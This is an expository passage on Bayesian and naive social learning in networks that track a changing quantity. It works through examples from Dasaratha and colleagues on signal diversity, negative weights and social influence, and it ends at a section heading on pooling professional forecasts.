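A large group whose members have equally good signals lags behind the changing quantity because they all mix new and old information in the same proportions. A planner could fix this by ordering half of them to use a different mixture. If some agents have better signals than others, no order is necessary, because agents with better signals rely on them more and the mixtures therefore differ.

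### A news example

Dasaratha and colleagues introduce the idea with an example involving a source, many media outlets and the public. Each period the source learns the state, which follows a random walk, and announces it. The outlets hear the announcement a period late, so in period t they know θ(t−1). Each outlet also has a noisy private signal about θ(t). Members of the public have no signals and see only the outlets' estimates, also a period late. If the state never changed, the outlets would pass on the announcement and everyone would know the truth. Because the state does change, the public can know at most θ(t−1) in period t.

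Suppose every outlet's signal has error variance 2. Each outlet puts a weight of 1/3 on its signal and 2/3 on the old announcement, so the average of very many outlets' estimates from last period is

(1/3)θ(t−1) + (2/3)θ(t−2).

The public's estimate of θ(t−1) therefore misses two thirds of the latest change, so its error is (2/3)² = 0.44 no matter how many outlets there are.

Now suppose that half the outlets have invested in covering the topic and have signals with error variance 1.5, while the other half have signals with error variance 3. Their own-signal weights are 0.4 and 0.25, and the two groups' averages are

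0.4θ(t−1) + 0.6θ(t−2) and 0.25θ(t−1) + 0.75θ(t−2).

The public now has two equations for two unknowns. Five times the first average minus four times the second is exactly θ(t−1).

The shared error can also be a mistake by the source rather than old information. In a 2019 version of the example, Dasaratha and colleagues keep the state fixed and give the source a noisy signal. Each group's average then mixes the truth with the source's mistake, which the same kind of subtraction removes.

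### The running example with two kinds of signal

Half the agents in the running example now have signals with error variance 1.5, and the other half have signals with error variance 3. The precisions are 2/3 and 1/3, so the average precision is still 0.5. F is again the forecast that all agents share.

If everyone knows last period's state, F has error variance 1, and an agent whose signal has precision p gives it a weight of p/(1+p). This weight is 0.4 for the better-informed agents and 0.25 for the others, as in the news example. The group averages are 0.4θ + 0.6F and 0.25θ + 0.75F, so five times the first minus four times the second is θ. Each generation can therefore recover the state the previous generation was trying to estimate.

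Suppose the shared forecast was 9 and the state turned out to be 12. The better-informed half's average estimate is 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 9 = 10.2, and the other half's is 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 9 = 9.75. Newcomers can recover the state from these two averages without knowing the forecast, because 5 × 10.2 − 4 × 9.75 = 12.

The method also works if the forecast was very bad. Suppose all agents start in period 0 with the same wrong estimate, with error variance 2. In period 1 they rely more on their own signals than usual, so the right multipliers for their estimates are about +3.15 and −2.15. By period 2 everyone knows the state of period 1. With identical signals, a group with the same start never gets its aggregation error below 0.484.

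With last period's state known, the error variances are 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6 for the better-informed half and 1/(1 + 1/3) = 0.75 for the other half. Both are lower than the 0.821 that everyone gets when all signals have error variance 2. Even the less-informed agents, whose own signals are worse than before, have more accurate estimates because their social signals have improved so much.

### The general result

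Dasaratha and colleagues prove that the method works in a broad class of random networks. They divide the agents into a fixed number of network types, such as departments of a firm. The probability that one agent links to another depends only on their types, so some types can have more links than others, or link mostly among themselves. Signal diversity holds if every type has a positive probability of linking to at least one type whose agents differ in signal precision.

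Theorem 1 states that under signal diversity there is a constant C such that, with probability approaching 1 as the number of agents n grows, the network has an equilibrium in which every agent's aggregation error is at most C/n. The probability comes from the random links, which always leave a small chance that someone has no neighbours.

No behaviour could make the error shrink faster than 1/d, where d is an agent's number of neighbours. Suppose the agent could see all its neighbours' raw signals from last period and everyone's signals from all earlier periods. The earlier signals could at best reveal the state two periods ago, which predicts last period's state with error variance 1. In the running example, the neighbours' signals add a precision of d/2, so the aggregation error is at least 1/(1 + d/2). The same argument gives a lower bound proportional to 1/d for any ρ strictly between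 −1 and 1 and any bounded range of signal variances.

Theorem 1 matches this bound in its dependence on the number of neighbours, but the constants can differ a lot. In the running example, the equilibrium error approaches 18/n as the group grows, while the lower bound approaches 2/n. So the agents need nine times as many neighbours to reach the same error as they would if they could see raw signals.

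The proof is easy when everyone sees everyone, because all agents then have the same F to subtract. In an incomplete network, agents have different neighbours and so different forecasts, and a subtraction could leave a large remainder. Dasaratha and colleagues solve this by counting paths. Two agents of the same type may share few neighbours, but in a large random network they have nearly the same number of two-step paths to agents of each type, so their social signals depend on almost the same mixture of earlier estimates.

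The proof then takes the set of situations in which all social signals are very accurate and agents of the same type have nearly the same errors. Two rounds of best responses lead from any situation in this set to another one in it. Dasaratha and colleagues conclude from Brouwer's theorem that the set, or its image after one round, contains an equilibrium. (This last step is incomplete in print. Brouwer's theorem needs a set with the right shape, such as a convex one, and the union of the set and its image need not be convex.)

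Giving the model a first period avoids this difficulty and the question of whether there are other, worse equilibria. Everyone starts with a raw signal, so all social signals are already accurate in period 1, and the two-round argument shows that they stay accurate. Dasaratha and colleagues show in their online appendix that, under signal diversity, the unique equilibrium path of this version has aggregation errors below C/n in every period.

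The result also holds for networks in which agents have far fewer neighbours than there are agents. If the number of neighbours grows like n^α for some positive α, the error is at most C/n^α. The proof uses longer paths because, when α is small, there are too few two-step paths to count reliably.

Agents in the model know which neighbours have good signals. Dasaratha and colleagues suggest in the 2019 version that imperfect knowledge would be enough, and the running example supports this. Suppose an agent labels each neighbour as better or less informed and is right 80% of the time. The average own-signal weight is then 0.37 among neighbours labelled better informed and 0.28 among the others, compared with 0.4 and 0.25 under perfect labelling. Because these weights still differ, the agent can recover the state by multiplying the two groups' average estimates by +8 and −7 and adding the results.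 The result is noisier, with an error of about 50/n instead of 18/n.

### How many neighbours it takes

The error of 18/n comes from the multipliers. A better-informed agent's estimate contains private noise with variance 0.4² × 1.5 = 0.24, and a less-informed agent's contains 0.25² × 3 = 0.1875. With n neighbours, half of each kind, the error of the +5/−4 rule is

(25 × 0.24 + 16 × 0.1875) / (n/2) = 18/n.

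More generally, if the average precision is 0.5 and the two precisions differ by Δ, the error is 2/(nΔ²). Halving Δ therefore quadruples the error. The last column of the table gives how many neighbours full cancellation needs to match the unlimited crowd with identical signals, whose aggregation error is 0.484.

| Signal variances | Multipliers | Error of full cancellation | Neighbours needed to match 0.484 |
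|---|---|---|---|
| 1.91 and 2.1 | +32, −31 | 882/n | about 1,820 |
| 1.67 and 2.5 | +8, −7 | 50/n | about 103 |
| 1.5 and 3 | +5, −4 | 18/n | about 37 |
| 1.33 and 4 | +3.5, −2.5 | 8/n | about 17 |

In an unlimited network, any difference between the neighbours' signals is enough to separate new information from old, but in a real network a small difference is nearly useless. Dasaratha and colleagues therefore call the theoretical result knife-edge.

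For an agent with 19 neighbours, about half of each kind, the +5/−4 rule has an error of 0.95. A plain average of the same neighbours has an error of 0.47, so fully cancelling the old information adds more error than it removes. The best weights lie between the two. If the neighbours knew the previous state, the best weights would be about +2 and −1, which leave some old information in the estimate but reduce the error to 0.32.

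Agents who choose their weights by Bayes' rule make this compromise automatically. The next table shows the equilibrium when everyone sees everyone, both for a group in which some signals have variance 1.5 and others 3, and for a group of the same size whose signals all have variance 2.

| Agents | Aggregation error, identical signals | Weights on the two halves | Aggregation error, different signals | Error variance, better-informed half | Error variance, less-informed half |
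|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.520 | +1.30, −0.30 | 0.426 | 0.709 | 0.929 |
| 20 | 0.502 | +1.87, −0.87 | 0.335 | 0.688 | 0.893 |
| 100 | 0.487 | +3.57, −2.57 | 0.132 | 0.637 | 0.809 |
| 600 | 0.485 | +4.66, −3.66 | 0.028 | 0.608 | 0.763 |
| Unlimited | 0.484 | +5, −4 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.750 |

Increasing the group from 20 agents to 600 lowers the aggregation error by more than 90% when signals differ, but by only about 3% when they are identical. In groups of 10 or 20, however, the less-informed half does worse (0.929 and 0.893) than it would if everyone had a signal of variance 2 (0.831 and 0.826). It benefits from different signals only in larger groups.

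All of this assumes that signal errors are independent. If the better-informed agents get some of their information from the same report, so that their signal errors have a correlation of 0.1, averaging can't remove the shared part, which has variance 0.1 × 0.24 = 0.024 in the group's average estimate. Multiplying that estimate by 5 raises this variance to 25 × 0.024 = 0.6, and the +5/−4 rule then does worse than the crowd with identical, independent signals, even in an unlimited network. Bayesian agents would settle on weights of about +2.2 and −1.2, with an aggregation error of 0.31. That is still better than 0.484, but more neighbours would not reduce it.

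Small mistakes about other people's weights do less damage. If the less-informed agents put a weight of 0.28 on their signals but an observer believes it is 0.25, the +5/−4 rule leaves 5 × 0.6 − 4 × 0.72 = 0.12 of the old forecast in the result, which causes a squared error of only about 0.014.

### Real networks, invented signals

Dasaratha and colleagues also simulated unequal signals on the real networks of the 43 Indian villages, where people have 19 neighbours on average, to see how much of the benefit remains in ordinary social networks. They gave a random half of the villagers a signal variance of 3 and the rest a variance of 1.5.

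The average aggregation error fell from 0.555 with equal signals to 0.470 with unequal ones, a drop 6.5 times the standard deviation between villages. Unequal signals helped much more than living in the village with the most favourable network. The gain was small at first as the signal variances moved apart, and at variances of 3 and 1.5 it was about half the gain from the most extreme difference tested.

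Comparing the effect with the spread between villages makes it look bigger than it is, because the villages differed so little. The error of 0.470 is still about five times the lower bound of 0.095 for 19 neighbours. It fell by 15%, compared with a third in the group of 20 where everyone sees everyone. A likely reason is that villagers' neighbours don't share a single forecast, so no subtraction can remove all the old information at once.

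The villagers' own estimates improve even less. With an aggregation error of 0.555, an agent whose signal variance is 2 has an error variance of about 0.840. With an aggregation error of 0.470, the error variance is about 0.72 for the better-informed villagers and about 0.95 for the others, which average 0.83. The average improves by about 1%, but the less-informed half has a larger error variance than 0.840.

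Part of the reason is that unequal signals are slightly worse on average even without any social learning. The comparison keeps villagers' average precision the same, although the appendix says it keeps their average payoff the same if everyone knows last period's state. The average error variance of villagers who know that state would be 0.675 with unequal signals and 0.667 with equal ones.

In an earlier version of the exercise, which did not hold total information fixed, Dasaratha and colleagues left the signal variance at 2 for the 92% of villagers with electricity and raised it to 5 for the rest. Although this gave the village less information overall, the median villager with electricity had better estimates in the vast majority of villages.

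### When worse signals help

In some cases, making one agent's signal less precise benefits everyone, including that agent (Corollary 1 of the published paper).

Suppose one agent in a very large group has a useless signal, while the others' signals are equally precise. That agent can do no better than announce the shared forecast F, and everyone can see its estimate. The estimate contains no private noise, so one such agent is enough. With σ² = 2, the other agents' average estimate is θ/3 + 2F/3. Three times that average minus twice the lone agent's estimate gives θ, so everyone learns last period's state.

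The other agents' error variance falls from 0.821 to 0.667. The agent who lost its signal also knows last period's state but nothing about the latest innovation, so its error variance rises from 0.821 to 1. Because this agent is worse off, the corollary does not apply to the running example.

Removing one agent's signal can benefit everyone only if the error variance under identical signals is above 1. At ρ = 0.9, this requires a signal variance above about 2.89. If all signals have variance 4, the equilibrium error variance is 1.18, and removing one agent's signal lowers it to 1 for that agent and 0.8 for the others. The published proof uses signals weak enough for this to happen, and by continuity the result also holds if one agent's signal is very poor rather than useless.

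Improving some agents' signals can make the group less accurate for the same reason. In the earlier unlimited network with signal variances of 1.5 and 3, upgrading the less-informed half to 1.5 makes all signals alike, and everyone's error variance becomes 0.697. The upgraded agents improve from 0.75, but the others get worse, from 0.6. The average error variance rises from 0.675 to 0.697.

Theorists have found other ways that differences between people help a group learn. In models where people act one after another, some agents may be "sacrificial lambs", who observe nobody and so reveal their own signals to everyone else. In the running example, such agents would have an error variance of 2.0. Signal diversity helps without requiring anyone to ignore their neighbours. As Dasaratha and colleagues point out, it works because agents use the same old information to different degrees.

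### Specialists

Recommending that half of a group be badly informed makes more sense when there are several things to know. Suppose a firm's staff must follow two independent quantities, such as demand and costs, each of which behaves like the state in the running example. Everyone can be a generalist, with a signal variance of 2 for each quantity. Or half the staff can specialise in demand and half in costs, with a signal variance of 1.5 for their own subject and 3 for the other.

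Each quantity then has better-informed and less-informed followers, as signal diversity requires. In an unlimited network, specialists have an error variance of 0.6 on their own subject and 0.75 on the other, while generalists have 0.821 on both, so specialists are more accurate even on the subject they know less about. If everyone specialised in demand, signals about each quantity would again be identical and this advantage would disappear.

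The next table adds up each person's error variances for the two quantities. The total precision of a person's two signals is always 1.

| Signal variance, own subject and other subject | 20 agents | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 (generalists) | 1.65 | 1.64 |
| 1.5 and 3 | 1.58 | 1.35 |
| 1.33 and 4 | 1.55 | 1.37 |
| 1 and no signal | 1.59 | 1.50 |

Complete specialisation is not the best choice in either column. It makes old information easy to remove, but it leaves each person with no new information about half of what they need to know. The best degree of specialisation is higher in a small group than in a large one, because each person has fewer neighbours' estimates to average out the noise.

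One familiar reason to specialise is that it may be cheaper, and another is that it may make it easier to reward people for good work. Dasaratha and colleagues give a separate reason, which would apply even if specialists gathered no more information in total than generalists. However, they take the precision of signals as given and leave open what people would choose to learn.

### Who has influence

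When agents use the DeGroot rule to estimate a fixed quantity, an agent's influence is the weight of its initial estimate in the final consensus. A group that follows a moving state never reaches a final consensus, so Dasaratha and colleagues define an agent's social influence as the total change in everyone's estimates, over all later periods, when noise raises that agent's private signal by one unit.

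The agent's own estimate rises by its own-signal weight wᵢ. In the next period, each neighbour's estimate changes by ρ times the weight that it gives to the agent, and the effect continues to spread in later periods. If W is the table of equilibrium weights on neighbours' estimates, then

SI(i) = wᵢ × [column total i of (ρW + ρ²W² + ρ³W³ + …)].

The sum equals (I − ρW)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix. It always converges in equilibrium, even though W may contain large negative weights. Otherwise, some agent's estimates would have infinite error variance, and that agent would do better to report its raw signal.

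In the very large group with identical signals, an agent puts a weight of 0.41 on its own signal, and others pass on 0.9 × 0.59 = 0.53 of any error each period. Its social influence is therefore 0.41 × (0.53 + 0.53² + …) = 0.46. When the signal variances are instead 1.5 and 3, a better-informed agent has an influence of about 2.4 and a less-informed one about −1.2. If a less-informed agent overestimates the state by chance, everyone else's estimates fall because others subtract its estimate. These effects last only one period, because the next generation subtracts them along with the rest of the old forecast.

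Influence rises more than in proportion to precision even when nobody's influence is negative. Proposition 6 covers a group in which everyone sees everyone and half have more precise signals. If the less-informed agents' influence is positive, the ratio of the two groups' influences is larger than the ratio of their precisions. The proof gives the ratio exactly. With P the error variance of the shared forecast, and A the better-informed half,

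SI(A)/SI(B) = (σ²_B/σ²_A) × [2P + nσ²_B − (n−2)σ²_A] / [2P + nσ²_A − (n−2)σ²_B].

For ten agents with signal variances of 2 and 2.5, P is 1.45. The better-informed agents have signals 25% more precise than the other group's and about five times the influence. As the other group's signals get worse, the denominator shrinks to zero and then turns negative, and agents begin to subtract that group's estimates.

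The effect is weaker but still large in sparse networks. Dasaratha and colleagues simulated random networks of 40 agents with five neighbours each, and divided the influence ratio by the precision ratio. The result was 1.51 for signal variances of 2 and 2.5, and 11.3 for variances of 2 and 5. For 1.5 and 3 it was 3.8, so agents with twice the precision had 7.6 times the influence.

The number of neighbours has a much simpler effect on influence. In a similar simulation, where all agents had a signal variance of 2 and between one and ten neighbours, influence was roughly proportional to the number of neighbours. The ratio of two agents' influences was always between 0.91 and 1.11 times the ratio of their numbers of neighbours. An agent with ten neighbours had about 5.3 times the influence of an agent with two.

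An agent's estimates are more accurate when it has a better signal or more neighbours, which is a reason to listen to it. An agent with a better signal also puts more weight on that signal, so its estimates contain more new information. But an agent with more neighbours relies more on what they said, which is older and may have reached others too. This cancels part of the benefit of the accuracy it gains from having more neighbours.

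DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) studied a standard version of the DeGroot model with a fixed state, in which agents choose good weights in the first round and keep them in every later round. An agent's influence in this model is proportional to the precision of its signal and to its number of neighbours. Agents with signal variance 1.5 would therefore have twice the influence of those with variance 3, instead of 7.6 times.

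## What is lost when shared history is ignored

The agents in DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel's model treat their neighbours' estimates as independent readings in every round, although they are independent only in the first. When the quantity moves, this mistake makes the whole group less accurate, because the agents don't try to remove the old information.

### Naive agents in the running example

Dasaratha and colleagues call an agent naive if it believes that its neighbours report only their private signals, overlooking that they also learn from neighbours of their own. The agent otherwise reasons correctly, multiplying the reports by ρ because they are a period old and allowing for the innovation. People often seem to reason in this naive way in experiments, according to *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017).

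In the running example, a naive agent sees a very large number of estimates and treats them as independent readings of last period's state. It concludes that their average equals that state, gives its own signal the benchmark's weight of 1/3, and expects an error variance of 0.667. But when all agents use that weight, the error variance is 0.917, only slightly below the 0.936 of a lone Kalman filter and well above the 0.821 of Bayesian agents.

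The calculation also works when signals differ. Let p be the precision of an agent's signal. A naive agent in a very large group puts p/(1+p) on its signal and 1/(1+p) on its forecast from the neighbours' average. It weights each neighbour by that neighbour's precision, so the share of old information in its social signal is the precision-weighted average of 1/(1+p). Call this share q. Averaging removes private noise, and what remains is q times the error of the shared forecast. With κ² for the aggregation error, the steady state must satisfy

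κ² = q²(ρ²κ² + 1), or κ² = q²/(1 − ρ²q²).

With identical signals, q is 2/3 and κ² is 0.444/0.64 = 0.694. When half the signals have variance 1.5 and half have variance 3, q is (2/3) × 0.6 + (1/3) × 0.75 = 0.65, and κ² is 0.642. The error variance is then 0.787 for the better-informed half and 1.043 for the others, or 0.915 on average. Signal diversity barely helps the naive agents, although it lowers the Bayesian agents' average from 0.821 to 0.675. The better-informed naive agents would do slightly better alone, since a Kalman filter with their signals has an error variance of 0.782.

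(The online appendix by Dasaratha and colleagues prints a different limit for κ². It does not contain ρ, and for identical signals of variance 2 it gives κ² = 3, which would make the average of a whole crowd worse than one neighbour's raw signal. The covariances printed in the same proof lead to the recursion above. A chart of naive learning in the main paper also has an axis that ends at 1.2, so the mistake seems to be confined to the printed formula.)

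That chart shows a network of 600 agents in which half have signal variance 2 and the other half's variance runs from 1 to 3. The Bayesian aggregation error peaks sharply where the two variances are equal and falls on both sides. The variety of signals doesn't matter for naive agents, so their error has no peak. By the recursion, it rises steadily from 0.41 to 0.81 as the second group's signals get worse.

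Having more neighbours can even make estimates worse. The next table uses identical signals of variance 2 and groups in which everyone sees everyone, including their own predecessor.

| Agents | Naive own-signal weight | Error variance, naive | Error variance, Bayesian equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.979 | 0.936 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.871 | 0.874 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.853 | 0.856 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.852 | 0.847 |
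| 10 | 0.37 | 0.875 | 0.831 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.911 | 0.822 |
| Unlimited | 0.33 | 0.917 | 0.821 |

Naive agents make two mistakes with opposite effects. They underrate each neighbour, whose estimate is more accurate than a raw signal, and they overlook the errors that neighbours share. In a group of two, the first mistake is larger. A naive agent expects the average of the two estimates to have an error variance of 1, but the variance is 0.65, so the agent relies on its own signal more than a Bayesian would. This benefits the group, and naive agents do slightly better than Bayesian ones. With four or more agents, the second mistake is larger, and each extra neighbour increases an agent's confidence more than its accuracy.

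Overconfidence does the most harm when signals are weak. On a random walk with signal variance σ² = 100, a naive crowd of unlimited size has an error variance of 49.8, compared with 9.5 for a lone Kalman filter and 6.9 for a Bayesian crowd. The naive crowd's error variance grows like σ²/2, so it does about as well as an agent with no memory that averages two raw signals. At ρ = 0.9 the state can't wander as far, but a lone filter still beats the naive crowd once σ² exceeds about 2.4.

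### Why averaging alone cannot reach the benchmark

Naive agents choose their weights badly, but Proposition 3 of Dasaratha and colleagues also applies to other averages. If no weight is negative and no agent puts more than some share w̄ < 1 on its own signal, every agent's aggregation error stays above a positive number that is the same for networks of every size.

1. Each estimate from last period puts at least 1−w̄ of its weight on estimates from the period before that.
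2. A social signal is an average of last period's estimates. Its weights are positive and add up to 1, so it also contains a share of at least 1−w̄ of those earlier estimates. Only a negative weight could cancel it.
3. The earlier estimates miss last period's innovation entirely, so the aggregation error is at least (1−w̄)².

If nobody puts more than half their weight on their own signal, the aggregation error can't fall below 0.25, however many neighbours people have.

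Frongillo and colleagues use a similar argument for the random walk to prove that fixed weights can't close the gap to the benchmark (their Theorem 16). For every agent to approach the last-state benchmark, its own-signal weight must approach the benchmark's, which is 1/3 with σ² = 2, and the old errors that reach it through its neighbours must vanish. But if everyone puts 2/3 on their neighbours, estimates two periods old have a weight of 4/9 in every new estimate. These miss the innovation in between, which alone adds (4/9)² = 0.20 to the error variance, so the two conditions contradict each other. In the running example the shortfall is 0.81 × 0.20 = 0.16, so anyone who uses the benchmark's weights gets an error variance of at least 0.827.

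Proposition 3 needs its limit on own-signal weights because some agents might report only their private signals. Anyone who sees many of these "sacrificial lambs" can learn last period's state by simply averaging their reports. If 23 people in a group of 1,000 report raw signals, and everyone else combines the average of those 23 with their own signal, the 23 have an error variance of 2.0 and the others have 0.697. The group's average is 0.727, much lower than in the Bayesian equilibrium, and no one uses a negative weight. In an unlimited population, a vanishing share of such reporters would be enough for the others to learn last period's state. But the reporters fall far short of the benchmark, so Frongillo and colleagues' theorem, which requires success for everyone, needs no exception.

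Reporters, who ignore everyone else's estimates, are unlikely to appear by accident where links go both ways. *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* (2018), an earlier version of Dasaratha and colleagues' paper, argues this by contradiction. If an agent learned last period's state almost perfectly by averaging, nearly all the weight in its average would have to fall on reporters. But those neighbours also see this agent's excellent estimates and would do better to use them. Their own estimates would then contain old information again. The same holds for Bayesian agents in any equilibrium where all the weights are positive.

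### Relying too little on one's own signal

Bayesian agents who use only positive weights are less accurate than they could be, even in small groups, which cannot reach the benchmark anyway. Proposition 4 of Dasaratha and colleagues covers networks where a chain of attention links every agent to every other and at least one agent has more than one neighbour. In these networks, if every weight in a Bayesian equilibrium is positive, some other set of constant weights would eventually make every agent more accurate.

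When an agent at its best weight shifts by a small amount ε towards its own signal, its error rises only in proportion to ε², because the error curve is flat at its lowest point. The shift also makes its estimate less dependent on the shared forecast, which lowers its covariance with the other estimates in proportion to ε. For a small enough shift, the gain to those who combine these estimates is therefore larger than the agent's loss. Since no weight is negative, lower covariances now can only lower errors later, and the benefit spreads to everyone along the chains of attention.

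In the running example, the unlimited Bayesian crowd puts a weight of 0.41 on private signals. If one generation raises this weight by 0.01 and all later generations do the same, the first generation's error variance rises by 0.0003, but the second's is 0.004 lower than it would have been, a gain twelve times as large as the loss. If every generation moves to the best common weight of 0.46, only the first is worse off. Its error variance rises from 0.821 to 0.829, while the second's is 0.811, the third's is 0.806, and later ones settle at 0.805.

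Frongillo and colleagues first found this loss in a simple case (their Theorem 13), where two agents track a random walk with signal variance 1. If each agent responds as well as it can to the other, the error variance settles at 2−√2, or about 0.5858, while a common weight of 0.604 gives 0.5847. The researchers conjecture that the same loss occurs in every group of two or more. A single agent loses nothing, because its best response is the Kalman filter.

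The loss is tiny in the example from *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* and often small elsewhere, except in large crowds with weak signals. The paper places 100 agents in a circle, where each sees only the two beside it, with ρ = 0.9. With a signal variance of 1, the equilibrium own-signal weight is 0.570 and the best common weight is 0.586. With a variance of 10, the weights are 0.192 and 0.234. By direct calculation, moving to the better weight lowers the error variance by about 0.1% in the first case and from 1.92 to 1.87 in the second.

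The same version points out that nothing is lost if every agent has exactly one neighbour. No agent then combines several estimates, so none gains from their independence. It wrongly extends this claim to naive agents. In the running example, a naive agent whose only neighbour is its predecessor has an error variance of 0.979, which a better weight would reduce to 0.936.

The proof of Proposition 4 has a gap where it covers naive agents. It assumes that a naive agent with two or more neighbours always overestimates the accuracy of their average, so that more weight on its own signal would help it and everyone else. In the running example, however, agents in groups of two or three underestimate that accuracy, and more weight on their own signals would do harm. In a group of two, slightly lowering that weight from 0.475 to 0.464 is better for both agents, so the conclusion still holds there,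 but for the opposite reason.

In experiments, people often give their private signals more weight than is best for them. Dasaratha and colleagues note that in this model, a moderate amount of this overweighting would help the group. *Free information disrupts even Bayesian crowds* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion, that unrestricted exchange of information can make a group's beliefs less accurate even when its members are ideal Bayesians.

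### When the quantity is fixed

Averaging without regard to shared history is much less harmful if the quantity doesn't move, because old information is then still correct. Suppose 100 naive agents all see one another and each gets a new signal of variance 2 every period. If the quantity is fixed, each agent gives its own signal a weight of 1/101 and the average of its neighbours' estimates the rest. Their long-run error variance is 0.0003, compared with 0.911 for the same agents when the quantity moves as in the running example. Perfect Bayesians would do only slightly better with the fixed quantity, since their error goes to zero.

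Naive learning about a fixed quantity can fail even when no agent has too much influence. *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* cites work by Akbarpour, Saberi and Shameli in which the members of society change over time, and the DeGroot rule does badly because newcomers don't know how precise their contacts' guesses are. According to *Granular DeGroot Dynamics* (2021), an arbitrarily small error in the updating can also carry everyone's opinion to infinity, whatever the truth is. If each agent rounds up by 0.01 in every round, the consensus rises by 0.01 per round for ever. Agents who keep mixing in fresh signals avoid this. With the naive weight of 1/3 on those signals and ρ = 0.9, the same rounding would add only 0.025 to their estimates in the long run.

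There is also a low limit on how fast agents can learn when they see only one another's choices. *The Social Learning Barrier* gives an example with two possible states, two actions, and private signals that are each correct 75% of the time. An agent's probability of choosing wrongly shrinks roughly like e^(−rt), where r is its learning rate. An isolated agent has a rate of 0.144, and n agents who could see one another's signals would learn at a rate of 0.144n. If they see only choices, the slowest learner's rate cannot exceed 0.549, which is less than the 0.576 that four agents would reach by sharing their signals.

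In a large group, a planner can get close to the limit by telling agents to follow their own past signals when these are decisive, and last period's majority otherwise. As with the 23 reporters, some agents can learn much faster if others give up learning. If half the group always acts on its latest signal, its members stay wrong a quarter of the time, while the other half learns at a rate that grows with the size of the group. The limit depends on each state having only one best action. If there were two, agents could use the choice between them to pass on their signals.

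Paying people to reveal more does not always help either. In *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning*, Brandl, Huang and Jain (2026) study people who act one after another on a fixed state. A planner chooses what each person sees and pays them based on their actions. Learning counts as efficient if the expected number of wrong actions is finite. For a broad class of signals that can be arbitrarily strong, Brandl, Huang and Jain prove that if learning is inefficient without the planner, no such scheme can make it efficient on a finite budget.

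### The case for simple rules

People may have good reasons to average anyway. *Granular DeGroot Dynamics* observes that exact inference about everyone's private information is very complex, and that people often don't know the network. Frongillo and colleagues concede that assuming agents know the covariances of one another's errors may be a strong assumption. A naive agent needs to know only the persistence ρ and the precision of its own and its neighbours' signals.

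How much accuracy agents lose depends on which knowledge they lack. The next table gives average error variances in the unlimited group of the running example. In the third row, agents with equally precise signals use the same weights, which are chosen to suit the whole group.

| Rule | Identical signals | Signal variances 1.5 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.917 | 0.915 |
| Naive average, but each agent gives it the right total weight | 0.821 | 0.828 |
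| Positive weights chosen for the group | 0.805 | 0.775 |
| Bayesian, with negative weights where useful | 0.821 | 0.675 |

An agent can move from the first row to the second by learning the error variance of its neighbours' average, which it can estimate from past records without knowing any individual covariances. When signals are identical, a Bayesian agent does no more than this, and everyone does better than either naive or Bayesian agents if they all put a weight of 0.46 on their own signals. When signals differ, overconfidence accounts for about a third of the gap between naive and Bayesian agents, and not subtracting accounts for the rest. Agents can recover some of the loss from not subtracting if, as in the third row, everyone listens only to the better-informed half, whose members put a weight of 0.57 on their own signals. This requires people to know who is well informed, and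 the well informed to rely on their own signals more than is best for them.

The remaining gain, from 0.775 to 0.675, requires negative weights and a large group. In a group of 20 with signal variances of 1.5 and 3, an agent that uses a plain average while the others use Bayesian weights has an aggregation error of 0.51 instead of 0.335. This raises its own error variance by only about 5% if it is better informed and 7% if it is not. To learn the Bayesian weights from experience, it would have to estimate 19 weights from past periods in which the state later became known. If those periods are treated as independent, the estimated weights do worse than a plain average until the agent has records of about 57 periods, or nearly five years of monthly periods. An agent that knows which neighbours are better informed needs far fewer, because it estimates only one weight for each half.

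Subtraction also magnifies any bias the agent doesn't know about. If the less-informed half of the unlimited group always reports 0.1 too high, the +5/−4 rule gives a social signal that is 0.4 too low, whereas the naive average is only 0.08 too high. But this bias raises the rule's aggregation error only from zero to 0.16, while the naive agents' error is 0.64 even without bias. The naive average becomes the better social signal only if the unknown bias exceeds about 0.2, a fifth of the typical innovation.

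## Pooling forecasts of a moving quantity from outside the network

An editor who combines forty economists' inflation forecasts into one published figure is outside their network. Agents in a network see one another's estimates a period late, but the editor sees everyone's current forecast and can keep a record of the earlier ones. With enough forecasters whose errors are independent, the editor could in principle work out the current state exactly, which no agent in the network can do. The plain mean, which most editors would publish, is much less accurate.

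### The mean lags behind the target

When each forecaster in the running example works alone with the Kalman filter, the weight on the newest signal is 0.47 and the error variance is 0.936. Averaging the forecasts of 40 such forecasters reduces the error variance to 0.382. With very many forecasters, their private noise cancels in the mean and the error variance falls to 0.368. The remaining error comes entirely from lag, so adding more forecasters would not reduce it.

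Suppose the forecasters expected the state to be 9 on average, and it turns out to be 12. Their mean estimate moves to 0.47 × 12 + 0.53 × 9 ≈ 10.4. Each forecaster was right to move only part of the way towards their own signal, because a single surprising signal may be mostly noise. But the average of all their signals contains almost no noise, so the mean should have moved to 12.

The editor can work out the missing part from the size of the move. The mean rose by 1.40 and is still 1.60 too low, which is 1.14 times the rise. In general, if the forecasters put a weight w on new signals,

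state − mean estimate = [(1−w)/w] × (mean estimate − what the mean forecast was before the new signals).

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, use this relation to measure how slowly real forecasters take in news. They regress the error of the mean forecast on its latest revision:

outcome − current mean forecast = c + b × (current mean forecast − previous mean forecast of the same outcome) + noise.

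If every forecaster had all the available information and reasoned perfectly, b would be zero, because nothing known today could predict tomorrow's error. If forecasters have separate noisy signals, b is (1−w)/w, so w = 1/(1+b). The value of b is the same however far ahead they forecast, because looking further ahead shrinks the predictable error and the revision by the same factor.

The same regression follows from a different model in which, each period, a share λ of forecasters learn nothing new and the rest learn everything. The mean is then a mixture of up-to-date and old forecasts, and b is λ/(1−λ). In the 2010 version of their paper, Coibion and Gorodnichenko also raise a third possibility, that forecasters deliberately smooth their forecasts because they dislike revising them. They found similar results for consumers and for expectations implied by financial markets, which makes this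 explanation less likely. The editor needs the same correction in all three cases.

### Estimates from professional forecasters

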